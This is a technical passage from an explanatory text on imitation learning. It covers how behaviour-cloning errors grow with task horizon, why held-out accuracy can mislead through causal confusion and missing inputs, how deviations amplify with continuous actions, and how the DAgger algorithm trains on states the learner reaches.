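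The problem is harder if the variation consists of slips that the clone should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who replaces the intended action with a random one with probability p at each step. A clone can learn to imitate this expert, slips included, from an amount of data that does not depend explicitly on H. But matching what the expert would do without slips can require about (1 − p)^(−H) times as much data, even if the learner knows how often slips occur and what they look like.

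That is roughly a factor of 400 for a 600-step drive if p is 1 per cent, and more than ten trillion if p is 5 per cent. When p is 1 per cent, only about 0.24 per cent of recorded drives contain no slip. If every slip permanently takes the car onto a different road, the recordings contain very few examples from the end of the intended route. A driver who soon corrects each slip provides many more of these examples, so ordinary driving should be far from this worst case.

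Sriraman and colleagues tested a severe version of the problem on small language models that add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. Their noisy expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each token until its first error, and after that wrote only random tokens. Cloning learned nothing useful, even from more than a million examples. A method that asked the same noisy expert about the model's own outputs reached perfect accuracy. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest of the methods tested.

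### Four experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on four tasks of adjustable length. In each task, the expert was a trained network, and the clone was a network of the same design that started from new random weights. The policy class therefore contained the expert's policy, or at least one very close to it. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every horizon. Under this scaling, the theory predicts that the gap will not grow with H unless the policy becomes harder to learn.

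Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for moving to the right without falling. In Beamrider, an Atari game, the policy sees the screen and chooses among nine actions to shoot down enemies. For a given number of recordings, as the horizon grew, the gap stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. They suspect it shrank because longer recordings contain more state-action pairs, which may help in an ordinary game even though they are useless in the worst case.

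These two tasks suit the theory well, because walking for 500 steps takes much the same skill as walking for 50. However, the theory cannot guarantee the Walker2d result, because that task has continuous actions. Cao and Xie point out that in general neither the 0-1 loss nor the log loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions.

The third task, Car, is a driving game on a grid. The car moves forward one row at a time, and the policy can keep it in its lane or move it one lane left or right. The policy sees only a limited number of rows ahead. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and hitting an obstacle or the edge of the grid ends any chance of reward. So one mistake can ruin the whole run, as in the example where the first mistake is permanent, but the gap rose only slightly with the horizon.

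In the fourth task, a small transformer received the start of a string with three kinds of brackets and had to close every open bracket in the right order. Given "([", for example, it could write "])". The horizon was the number of symbols still needed, and the reward was 1 for a valid string. Here, with the number of recordings fixed, the gap clearly grew with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to a harder policy, because longer strings can require the network to keep track of more open brackets. The theorem allows for such growth through the size of the policy class. To check their explanation, they computed the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert network's weight matrices, a rough measure of the network's complexity. This measure rose substantially with H for the brackets and much less for Car. That fits their explanation, but the measure is only a proxy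 for the size of the class, and two tasks are too few to rule out other causes.

In one Walker2d training run with 500 recordings of 500 steps each, the log loss on separate recordings predicted reward well. Training with squared error instead produced several versions of the policy with almost the same error but quite different rewards.

### When the policy class does not contain the expert

No engineer can be sure that a network can represent a human driver's policy exactly. The network may be too small, or the driver may use information that the camera does not record. If the policy class is misspecified in this way, the argument that bad policies will fail to match n drives no longer works, because even the best policy in the class may fail to match them.

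Minimising the number of wrong steps can then select the worse policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose the class contains only two policies, A and B, for the 600-step drive. A makes a single error on 6 per cent of drives, but that error loses all 600 points. B is wrong at every step on 0.02 per cent of drives. A has the lower per-step error rate, 0.01 per cent against 0.02 per cent, so minimising the 0-1 loss selects A. But A loses 36 points per drive on average, while B loses at most 0.12.

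One might hope that the log loss would avoid this, since it allows a comparison of whole trajectories. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that it does not. They compare the learned policy with the best one in the class and look for a guarantee of the form

D² of the learned policy ≤ C × (lowest D² in Π) + a term that shrinks with more data.

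If C is a constant, a longer task does not increase the penalty for misspecification. For the log loss, C can be infinite, because a policy that gives zero probability to a single recorded action has an infinite log loss, however good it is otherwise. Even if the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times the policy's, C can be of order H log W.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example that is simple enough to calculate. A program receives a prompt and writes a sequence of H zeros and ones. After an ordinary prompt, every digit should be a fair coin flip. After a rare prompt, which comes up once in H times, every digit should be a one. The program has a single adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. It writes a one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) after the rare prompt and 1/(1 + exp(−θ/√H))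 after an ordinary one. For H = 10,000, the two extreme settings compare as follows:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one after an ordinary prompt (correct value 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Probability of a one after the rare prompt (correct value 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Average log loss per sequence above that of a perfect model | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Largest possible loss of reward, as a share of R | 0.01% | 20% |

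With θ = 0, the program is perfect after ordinary prompts and fails only after the rare one, so it can lose at most one ten-thousandth of the reward. But the log loss adds up over all 10,000 digits of a rare sequence, reaching about 6,930 at θ = 0 and about 3,130 at θ = 1. This difference is large enough to affect the average, and the log loss is lowest at θ = 1.

The drawback is a slight bias after every ordinary prompt. The program now writes 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is about 50, so the bias is half a standard deviation. A reward that depends on whether the number of ones exceeds some threshold could fall by up to 20 per cent of its range. More data would not help, because this calculation already treats the probabilities as perfectly known.

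### Better estimators and their computational cost

The difficulty extends beyond the log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that constructs its policy one step at a time must have a C of at least order H in some tasks, even if it knows the expert completely. This covers every training objective that sums a separate loss for each step, provided the steps do not share parameters. However, the lowest D² in their construction is 2^(−H). For H = 20, that is about one in a million, so even 20 times as much would hardly matter. They leave open whether the same limit holds for larger errors. The example from Jiang and colleagues has a shared parameter and a larger best error, of order 1/H, but it concerns only the log loss.

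The recordings do contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics. It compares two policies by the ratio x of their probabilities for a whole trajectory, and gives that trajectory a score of

(√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1).

The score lies between −1 and 1, so a rare sequence of 10,000 ones can contribute at most 1 to it in absolute value, whereas the same sequence changes the log loss by about 3,800. For each candidate, the method finds the rival that beats it by the most, then selects the candidate whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage. This achieves a constant C and needs about as many recordings as the log loss does when the class contains the expert.

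The search over pairs is impractical for a large neural network but feasible for a short list of candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues use it to choose among several policies trained with the log loss on different parts of the data. This makes the result more reliable but leaves a factor of order H.

They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can match the ρ-estimator. Their result covers models that calculate each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that parity functions, which test whether a sum of selected bits is odd or even, are hard to learn from noisy examples. If that assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant C for all such models, or even one that grows only as a power of log H. This left open whether an efficient algorithm could reduce C to something like √H.

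Jiang and colleagues answered that question for sequences of zeros and ones. Before each update, their algorithm reduces the influence of the few trajectories with extreme gradients, but adds back a small multiple of the ordinary gradient so that it still learns from every trajectory. It achieves a C of order √H, or of order d if the model has fewer than √H adjustable numbers. They also prove that, if d may be arbitrarily large, no efficient algorithm that returns a policy from the class can improve on √H by more than a constant factor unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm could do better by returning a policy from outside the class.

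For H = 10,000, √H is 100. The bound on lost reward depends on D rather than D², so the penalty in reward is a factor of about 10, compared with 100 when C is of order H. These figures ignore constants, and nobody has yet shown a similar improvement for the large networks used in practice.

In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue that C grows with H because error is measured by D². They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log loss per sequence minus that of a perfect model. The KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, and training with the log loss minimises it directly. They prove that this training comes within a constant factor of the lowest KL divergence in the class at any horizon, as long as the log ratio between the expert's and the policy's probabilities is bounded at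 every step. The horizon instead affects the error due to limited data, which is of order H log|Π|/n for a shared policy. They prefer this because more data can reduce that error, but not the error due to misspecification.

By this measure, training succeeds in the example with the rare prompt, since 0.44 is the lowest KL divergence that any θ can achieve. But a KL divergence of 0.44 guarantees only that the loss of reward is at most 47 per cent of R. At θ = 0, the KL divergence is higher, at 0.69, but the program can lose no more than 0.01 per cent of R. Coming close to the lowest KL divergence therefore does not ensure a good choice of policy for earning reward.

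## Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Engineers usually test a clone on demonstrations that they kept out of training. This measures how well the clone predicts the expert, but not how well it acts, and it can rank two policies in the wrong order. Wang and co-workers found an example in 2019, when they trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks received an overhead image, and one also received the car's recent positions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, reproduce the results:

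| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity, a measure based on the log loss (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove only about half as far. The collision counts are noisy, with a spread almost as large as the average, but this network did worse on all three driving measures.

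### Inputs that give the answer away

Suppose the lane-keeping car receives its previous command along with the camera image, and the driver changes command 12 times in a 600-step drive. One policy repeats the previous command. On the driver's recordings, it is wrong only at those 12 steps, so its per-step error is 2 per cent. Another policy uses only the camera image and also makes 12 errors, scattered over the drive. Both policies have a held-out accuracy of 98 per cent.

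On the road, the first policy receives its own previous command instead of the driver's, so it repeats the same command for the whole minute and the car leaves its lane at the first bend. The second policy can correct most of its errors a step or two later. The held-out test doesn't measure this difference because it supplies the driver's previous command at every step. Counting the drives on which a policy matches the driver throughout doesn't reveal the difference either, since both policies disagree with the driver at least once on every drive.

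De Haan and colleagues call this kind of failure *causal confusion*. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings well, but the light is an effect of braking, so the network will not start to brake when a pedestrian steps into the road. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to predict braking from other cues, such as the pedestrian.

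To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they added the action as an extra number. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they displayed it as a small digit on the screen. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but replaced the extra number with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and left out the digit in the Atari games.

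All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Networks that didn't receive the previous action as input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action as a digit had a lower held-out loss than the network that didn't, but also a lower score.

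Statistics on the recordings did not identify the previous action as the misleading input. In MountainCar, it carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Standard methods for finding causes check whether an input still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs dropped below 0.03 bits on this test. These methods would therefore have rejected the true causes as well, because the previous state and action exactly determine the car's position and speed.

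An experiment can test whether the brake light causes the driver to brake. If someone switches the light on by hand and the driver doesn't brake, the light is not a cause. De Haan and colleagues automated this by training one network with random subsets of its inputs masked and giving it a list of the masked inputs, so that it contained a policy for every subset. They then ran the network with different masks and used the total reward of each run to estimate how much each input helped or hurt.

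The 30 inputs used for Pong have about a billion subsets, but the method estimates one weight per input instead of testing every subset. It found the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched the reward that the same kind of network achieved without the digit. However, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, and they left more realistic cases to future work.

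### The car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found causal confusion without planting a misleading cue. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, they used the CARLA driving simulator to train networks that took as input a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction". In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, because most stops at a red light last many frames. The networks learned that zero speed predicts no acceleration, and some of them never drove off again after stopping. The researchers call this the *inertia problem*.

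Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of runs that failed because the car stood still grew with the amount of data, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. They suggest that most of the added hours show the same few common behaviours, so the amount of data grows faster than its variety.

They reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as an additional task. The part of the network that processes images then has to represent visual cues to speed, such as a clear road or a green light, and depends less on the speedometer. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in a town and weather that the training data did not include:

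| Traffic | Without speed estimation | With speed estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 13 | 24 |

Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) later argued that such problems are worst in models that receive many variables, such as speed and earlier commands, because the training data contain fewer examples of each possible combination.

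Other researchers looked for remedies that need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) directly targets the previous action, for cases where engineers already suspect that it is misleading the policy. Its method trains on recordings alone, without running the policy. The method of Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead requires being able to choose the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that under certain assumptions it never masks an input that influences the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control systems.

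Larger models still have this problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), general-purpose robot policies can tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and vision-language-action models react little to changes in the instruction's wording. Each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Asking the expert about states the policy reaches is a general remedy, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

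Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame covariate shift. The accounts overlap, because a shortcut does no harm until the policy's own actions break the pattern the shortcut relies on. But they suggest different remedies. Removing a misleading input may be enough if that input is the cause, while a policy that has never received images from the edge of the lane needs new data.

### Facts that only the expert knows

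Removing an input does not help if the problem is a missing input. Suppose a driver delivers parcels to either a north or a south depot, each equally often. The driver knows the destination, but the camera never shows it. At each junction, the driver turns towards the correct depot 90 per cent of the time. The clone receives the camera images and the list of earlier turns.

Suppose the clone has learned the recordings perfectly. At the first junction, it turns north with probability 0.5. In the recordings, when the first turn is north, the depot is in the north with probability 0.9, so the driver's next turn is also north with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After its own first turn north, the clone therefore turns north again with probability 0.82. When the first three turns in the recordings are all north, the depot is in the north with probability 0.999.

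For the driver's turns, this reasoning is correct. But the clone chose its first turn at random, so the turn contains no information about the address, and the probability is still 50 per cent. Now suppose the camera picks up a parcel label that names the correct depot 80 per cent of the time, and the label says "south":

| | Clone's calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of north to south from the three turns | 729 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
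| Odds from the label | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Probability that the depot is in the north | 99.5% | 20% |
| Probability of turning north next | 90% | 26% |

The clone nearly always ignores the label, even though it predicts the driver's turns as well as these inputs allow and has the lowest possible held-out log loss. More recordings would not change its behaviour. The guarantees for whole trajectories do not apply, because they assume the policy's input contains everything the expert's choice depends on.

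Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows which is which, so in every recording the expert opens a box and finds the prize. A model trained on these recordings opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

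The remedy is to treat actions differently depending on who chose them. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the past actions and o the observations. For a recording of the expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

If the policy chose the actions itself, the middle factor has to go:

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Statisticians call this an intervention and write do(a) instead of a. The policy can still learn about θ from the consequences of its actions, through P(o | θ, a), but not from the fact that it chose them. It can then draw a value of θ from the updated probabilities and do what the expert would do if that value were true. Ortega and colleagues note that this comes to match the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

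The correction requires a model of θ and its influence on the expert, which recordings of actions and images alone do not supply. The correction has no effect when the input reveals the hidden fact. If the camera image showed the delivery address, the earlier turns would add no information, and both formulas would give the same answer. Rich observations often reveal nearly as much, so self-delusion need not be severe in practice.

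### When some mistakes are unavoidable

A missing input can also force the policy to make mistakes, regardless of how it handles its own past actions. Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a junction, and the driver understands the officer's hand signals but the car's vision system cannot tell "go" from "stop". If the two signals are equally common, a policy that always goes and a policy that always waits will each choose a different action from the driver half the time at such junctions. They have the same held-out error, even though the first will drive into crossing traffic and the second will only lose some time.

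*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* gives hand signals as one example of where a learner cannot fully copy its expert, and a humanoid robot whose joints differ from a person's as another. Even a robot of the same model as the one in the demonstrations may have slightly different dimensions because of wear or manufacturing. The paper separates the resulting error from errors caused by too few demonstrations or imperfect training, because neither more data nor more computation removes it. To find out which of its unavoidable mistakes seriously hurt its performance, the learner has to act in the environment or have a model of it.

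If the learner knows exactly how the environment responds, it can calculate the state-action distribution of every policy in a finite class and pick one close to the expert's. The paper's method for this, called STILE, has a performance gap of at most

3/(1 − γ) × (smallest distance in Π) + a term that shrinks as 1/√N,

where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon in a task without a fixed end. If it is 600 and the smallest distance is 0.02, the first term is 36 points. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the penalty that Rohatgi and colleagues found for the log loss can grow faster when the class lacks the expert. But it is a result about how much data is needed, not a practical way to train a large network.

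For practical use, the paper uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner has to practise earning the reward it infers. Earlier work greatly reduced this practice by starting each attempt from a state in the expert's demonstrations. This can fail if the learner is less capable than the expert. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it.

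The paper therefore suggests also starting from states that a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of the same robot doing the task less well can provide such states. In simulated control and walking tasks with several kinds of mismatch, the learner improved more when the recordings covered those states better.

### Deviations that grow

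With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the policy will almost never match the expert exactly. What matters is whether the resulting deviation shrinks or grows. Suppose it grows by 10 per cent a step:

d_{t+1} = 1.1 × d_t

If a deviation grows by 10 per cent a step, 1 millimetre becomes 2.6 millimetres after 10 steps, 12 centimetres after 50 and almost 14 metres after 100. Halving the initial deviation delays this growth by only about seven steps. If deviations instead shrank by 10 per cent a step, the total would never exceed a centimetre, even with a new error of 1 millimetre at every step.

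One might expect exponential growth only in tasks that are unstable to begin with, such as balancing a pole. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that it can also happen in very stable ones. They require the effect of any disturbance to die out exponentially. If two runs start in states x₁ and x′₁ and receive actions u and u′, then for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1,

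‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ_k Cρ^(t−k)‖u_k − u′_k‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. This has to hold both for the machine on its own and for the machine with the expert in control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that similar states lead to similar actions. The learner does not know how the machine responds to actions.

A simplified example illustrates how a clone can still make such a machine unstable. Let x be the deviation, and suppose a lever u pushes the machine one way or the other depending on its wiring:

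| | Wiring A: next x = 0.6x + u | Wiring B: next x = 0.6x − u |
|---|---|---|
| No action (u = 0) | 0.6x | 0.6x |
| Expert for wiring A (u = −0.5x) | 0.1x | 1.1x |
| Expert for wiring B (u = 0.5x) | 1.1x | 0.1x |

The machine is stable on its own, and each expert makes it more stable. But if a clone copies the expert for the wrong wiring, the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step. In this example, the clone could avoid that growth by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which doing nothing fits the demonstrations badly and the demonstrations do not determine which machine the learner has.

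Their main theorem compares the error on the expert's states with the extra cost when the policy acts. Some learner can reduce the first to order ε_n = n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations and s and k are numbers that fix how hard the expert is to learn. But for any learner that returns a smooth policy, some task in the family has an extra cost of at least order

min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

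where L and M limit how sharply the policy may react to a change of state. The factor 1.05^H is about 132 for H = 100 and 17,000 for H = 200. If s = k, so that ε_n is 1/n, ten times as many demonstrations compensate for only about 47 extra steps.

The theorem depends on the type of policy, not the training method, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, and even to learners that know the reward. It covers deterministic policies and those that add the same random noise in every state. In a simulation of a difficult task from the family, a clone trained with squared error drifted further and further off course, and sending no commands eventually did better than any learned policy.

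A learner that knows the machine's dynamics can avoid exponential growth in error by restricting itself to policies that keep the machine stable. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also prevent the growth, even for plain cloning. Policies that are not smooth, that use past states, or that vary their randomness with the state can avoid the growth in this particular construction, which may partly explain why action chunks help. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine is unstable on its own, no method can avoid exponential growth in general from demonstrations alone.

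### What binning does and does not change

The quadratic bound H²ε holds for any environment. It doesn't contradict these results, because ε counts every difference from the expert's action as a complete error. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that has to estimate a smooth function from n exact samples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n while its 0-1 loss is still 1, because its answer is almost never exactly right. The bound is uninformative when the 0-1 loss is this high.

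Dividing the steering angle into bins makes exact agreement possible again, because a classifier can choose the same bin as the driver at every step. The bounds then apply to the gap between the clone and a driver whose commands are rounded to the nearest bin. They do not cover the gap between that driver and the real one, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding errors can also grow exponentially with the horizon.

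If deviations grow by 10 per cent a step, using ten times as many bins means they take only about 24 more steps to reach the same size. If deviations die out, Cao and Xie's upper bounds limit the total effect of rounding. There is no rounding error if the expert's controls were already discrete, as with the car's three commands.

Engineers can sometimes change how strongly a machine magnifies errors. Many robot arms have a controller that pulls each joint towards the position chosen by the policy, much like a spring with a damper. For a single joint with independent errors, Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, gives the long-run variance of the joint's position error as

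σ² × stiffness / (2 × damping),

where σ² measures the size of the policy's prediction errors. Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts the variance to a quarter. Even if these settings made the expert's commands harder to predict and doubled σ², the arm would still follow the expert more closely than before.

Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on held-out loss multiplied by the controller's amplification. The analysis assumes small deviations and mostly independent errors, so it applies better to sensor noise than to a policy that is consistently wrong. But it agrees with experiments by Bronars and co-workers, cited by Seo, in which soft, heavily damped controller settings gave both a higher held-out loss and a higher success rate.

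### Training noise

Even two versions of the same network, a few training steps apart, can perform very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied this in Walker2d, the simulated two-legged figure, with a horizon of 1,000 steps. They made the task as easy as they could for cloning, with 1,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert and a network able to represent the expert's policy. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung up and down, sometimes sharply from one update to the next.

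The swings come from the randomness of training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so it moves the weights in a slightly wrong direction. This hardly affects the average prediction error, but over 1,000 steps it can determine whether the figure falls. The swings continued when Block and colleagues used new demonstrations for every update, so a shortage of data was not the cause. They tested 278 variations, and neither changes to the network's size or design nor the usual methods against overfitting removed the swings. Larger batches and smaller updates helped but made training much slower.

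They explain the effect with a simple model that has one adjustable weight. The loss is half the squared distance between the weight and its best value, while the reward collapses once that distance exceeds some limit. If the limit is 0.1, moving from a distance of 0.09 to 0.11 raises the loss only from 0.004 to 0.006 but makes the reward collapse. If random updates scatter the weight around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will be beyond the limit about a third of the time.

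Averaging the weights over many updates reduces the scatter. Block and colleagues keep a second copy of the network and, after each update, move it a small fraction γ of the way towards the current weights:

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × current weights

In the simple model, if averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, the averaged weight will be beyond the limit less than once in a thousand times. In the experiments, the averaged networks had much steadier rewards and never did worse. Averaging isn't necessary for every task, because the swings were milder for a simulated humanoid and harmless for a simulated quadcopter.

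Results can also vary between training runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained their driving network 12 times with different random seeds and found that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. Starting from a network already trained on photographs only reduced the variation to 38 per cent in dense traffic, but reduced it from 23 to 4 per cent in an empty town. Two networks that differed only in their seed also failed in different ways. One hit other cars more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time.

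Averaging steadies a policy but does not change which errors training corrects first. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, address this by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The machine with the unknown wiring illustrates the problem. With wiring A, the expert uses u = −0.5x. A clone that uses u = 0.5x is wrong by x at every step, but if the expert keeps the variance of x at 0.0001, the clone's average squared error is only 0.0001. Another clone might respond correctly to x but slightly wrongly to some harmless input, with an average squared error of 0.01. The first clone has a hundred times less held-out error, but its deviation grows by 10 per cent a step.

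Ordinary training corrects the first clone slowly, because an input that barely varies in the recordings contributes little to the gradient. The new method rescales each layer's gradient according to how much the layer's inputs vary together:

rescaled gradient = gradient × Σ⁻¹

Here Σ is a matrix of the average products of the layer's inputs. Multiplying by its inverse strengthens the correction in directions that are rare in the recordings and weakens it in common ones. The result then goes to a standard optimiser such as Adam or Muon, which sets the size of the step.

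Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the simulated humanoid with four standard optimisers, and it raised the final reward with each. It also raised success rates in two difficult robot tasks, hanging up a tool and passing an object between two arms, although the training loss was equal or higher. With it, a three-billion-parameter language model solved more school mathematics problems at most learning rates, again without a lower training loss. All the robot experiments used averaged weights, so the new optimiser adds to that earlier remedy rather than replacing it.

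### Running the policy

These failures may not appear in the held-out loss, so engineers have to run the policy and measure the result, in a simulator if the task is dangerous. The held-out loss still helps find software errors and overfitting. In some settings it also predicts reward well, as in the Walker2d run with log loss that Foster and colleagues describe, but only trial runs can confirm that it does so for a new task.

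A few runs give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. Reliably detecting a difference between 80 and 85 per cent takes about 900 runs of each policy. The runs should also come from several separately trained networks, because results differ between seeds.

The rules for scoring a run matter too. An earlier CARLA benchmark let a run continue after a crash and counted it as a success if the car reached its goal. Codevilla and colleagues end the run at the first serious collision and count it as a failure. This also avoids having to decide whether a car that leaves the road and then hits a wall has made one mistake or two.

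Trial runs can also help engineers find the cause of a failure. If a policy works only when they replace its previous-action input with random values, it was probably copying that action. A robot that does the same thing whatever instruction it is given has probably learned to ignore instructions.

Engineers often test many checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training, and keep the one that scores best. Selecting a checkpoint this way inflates its score. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70 per cent and each gets 20 trials, the best will typically score 85 or 90 per cent. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a fresh set of trials to estimate its true success rate.

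## Training on the states the learner reaches

A clone has no examples from the states its own mistakes lead to, and nobody can list those states in advance. Ross and colleagues proposed finding them by letting the learned policy act, and then asking the expert what to do there. They call their algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings, as in cloning.
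2. Let the current policy act, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each saved state.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

The new data are *on-policy* because the learner's own actions produced the states. After the last round, engineers keep the policy that did best in validation. Language model developers use a similar loop, called on-policy distillation.

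### One round on the road

Suppose the lane-keeping policy has learned from 100 recorded drives and now makes 20 drives of its own, which adds 12,000 images. The driver looks at each image and gives the command that he or she would have issued. With the invented shares and error rates used earlier, the collection looks like this:

| Position of the car | Rows from the driver's 100 drives | Rows from the policy's 20 drives | Policy commands the driver corrects |
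|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 58,200 | 9,600 | 96 |
| Close to a marking | 1,800 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Over a marking | 0 | 600 | 360 |

The policy's 20 drives supply as many rows close to a marking as the driver's 100 drives did. They also supply the first rows from beyond a marking, 600 in all. More than half of the 636 corrections are for positions that had no examples before.

The car follows the policy's commands, and the driver's answers are used only as labels. If the policy keeps steering left, the next images show the car further left, and the driver labels those too.

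The retrained policy will make different mistakes and reach different states, so one round is rarely enough. The old rows stay in the collection because a later policy may keep to the centre of the lane for a whole round. Training only on that round's images could make the policy lose its ability to recover and start drifting again.

Early policies can be so poor that they spend most of a run in states a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose each action with probability β during data collection, and they reduce β from round to round. If β starts at 1 and halves every round, the expert makes half the choices in round 2 but fewer than one in 600 from round 11 on. In the simplest version, the learner chooses every action after the first round, and Ross and colleagues report that this version often performs best.

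### What one wrong action costs

DAgger aims for a low error rate on the learner's own states. How much this is worth depends on how well the expert could repair a mistake. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected reward from step t to the end if action a comes first and the expert makes every later choice. The *recoverability* of the task is

μ = the largest value of Q_t(s, π*(s)) − Q_t(s, a) over all states, actions and steps.

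μ is the largest loss in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately. When μ is small, the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

To bound the performance gap, Ross and colleagues imagine a series of runs in which the learned policy hands over to the expert one step later each time. For a task with three steps, there are four such runs:

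| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | expert | expert | expert |
| 1 | policy | expert | expert |
| 2 | policy | policy | expert |
| 3 | policy | policy | policy |

Let J_t be the expected reward of run t. Run 0 earns J(π*) and run H earns J(π̂), so the gap is the sum of the differences between neighbouring runs:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (J₀ − J₁) + (J₁ − J₂) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H)

Runs t − 1 and t are the same until step t. The learned policy is in control up to then, so both arrive in a state from its own distribution. At step t, the expert chooses in one run and the policy in the other, and from the next step on the expert chooses in both. The runs can therefore differ only if the policy disagrees with the expert at step t. Call the probability of this ε_t. By the definition of μ, a disagreement costs at most μ, so J_{t−1} − J_t is at most με_t. Adding up all H differences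 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε,

where ε is now the average disagreement on the learner's own states. In the bound H²ε for cloning, it was the average on the expert's states.

Suppose a single wrong command adds at most six steps outside the lane if the driver then takes over, so μ = 6. With the 5.3 per cent error rate from the example, the bound is 191 points out of 600. If further rounds bring the error rate down to 0.1 per cent, the bound falls to 3.6 points.

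### When recovery is easy and when it is impossible

μ is small whenever the expert soon gets back to the states it would have been in anyway. If the effect of a mistake on the expert's later states fades by 10 per cent a step, for example, μ is of order 10, however long the task is. It is at most 1 if the reward only counts agreement with the expert, as in the three-state example with the slip road.

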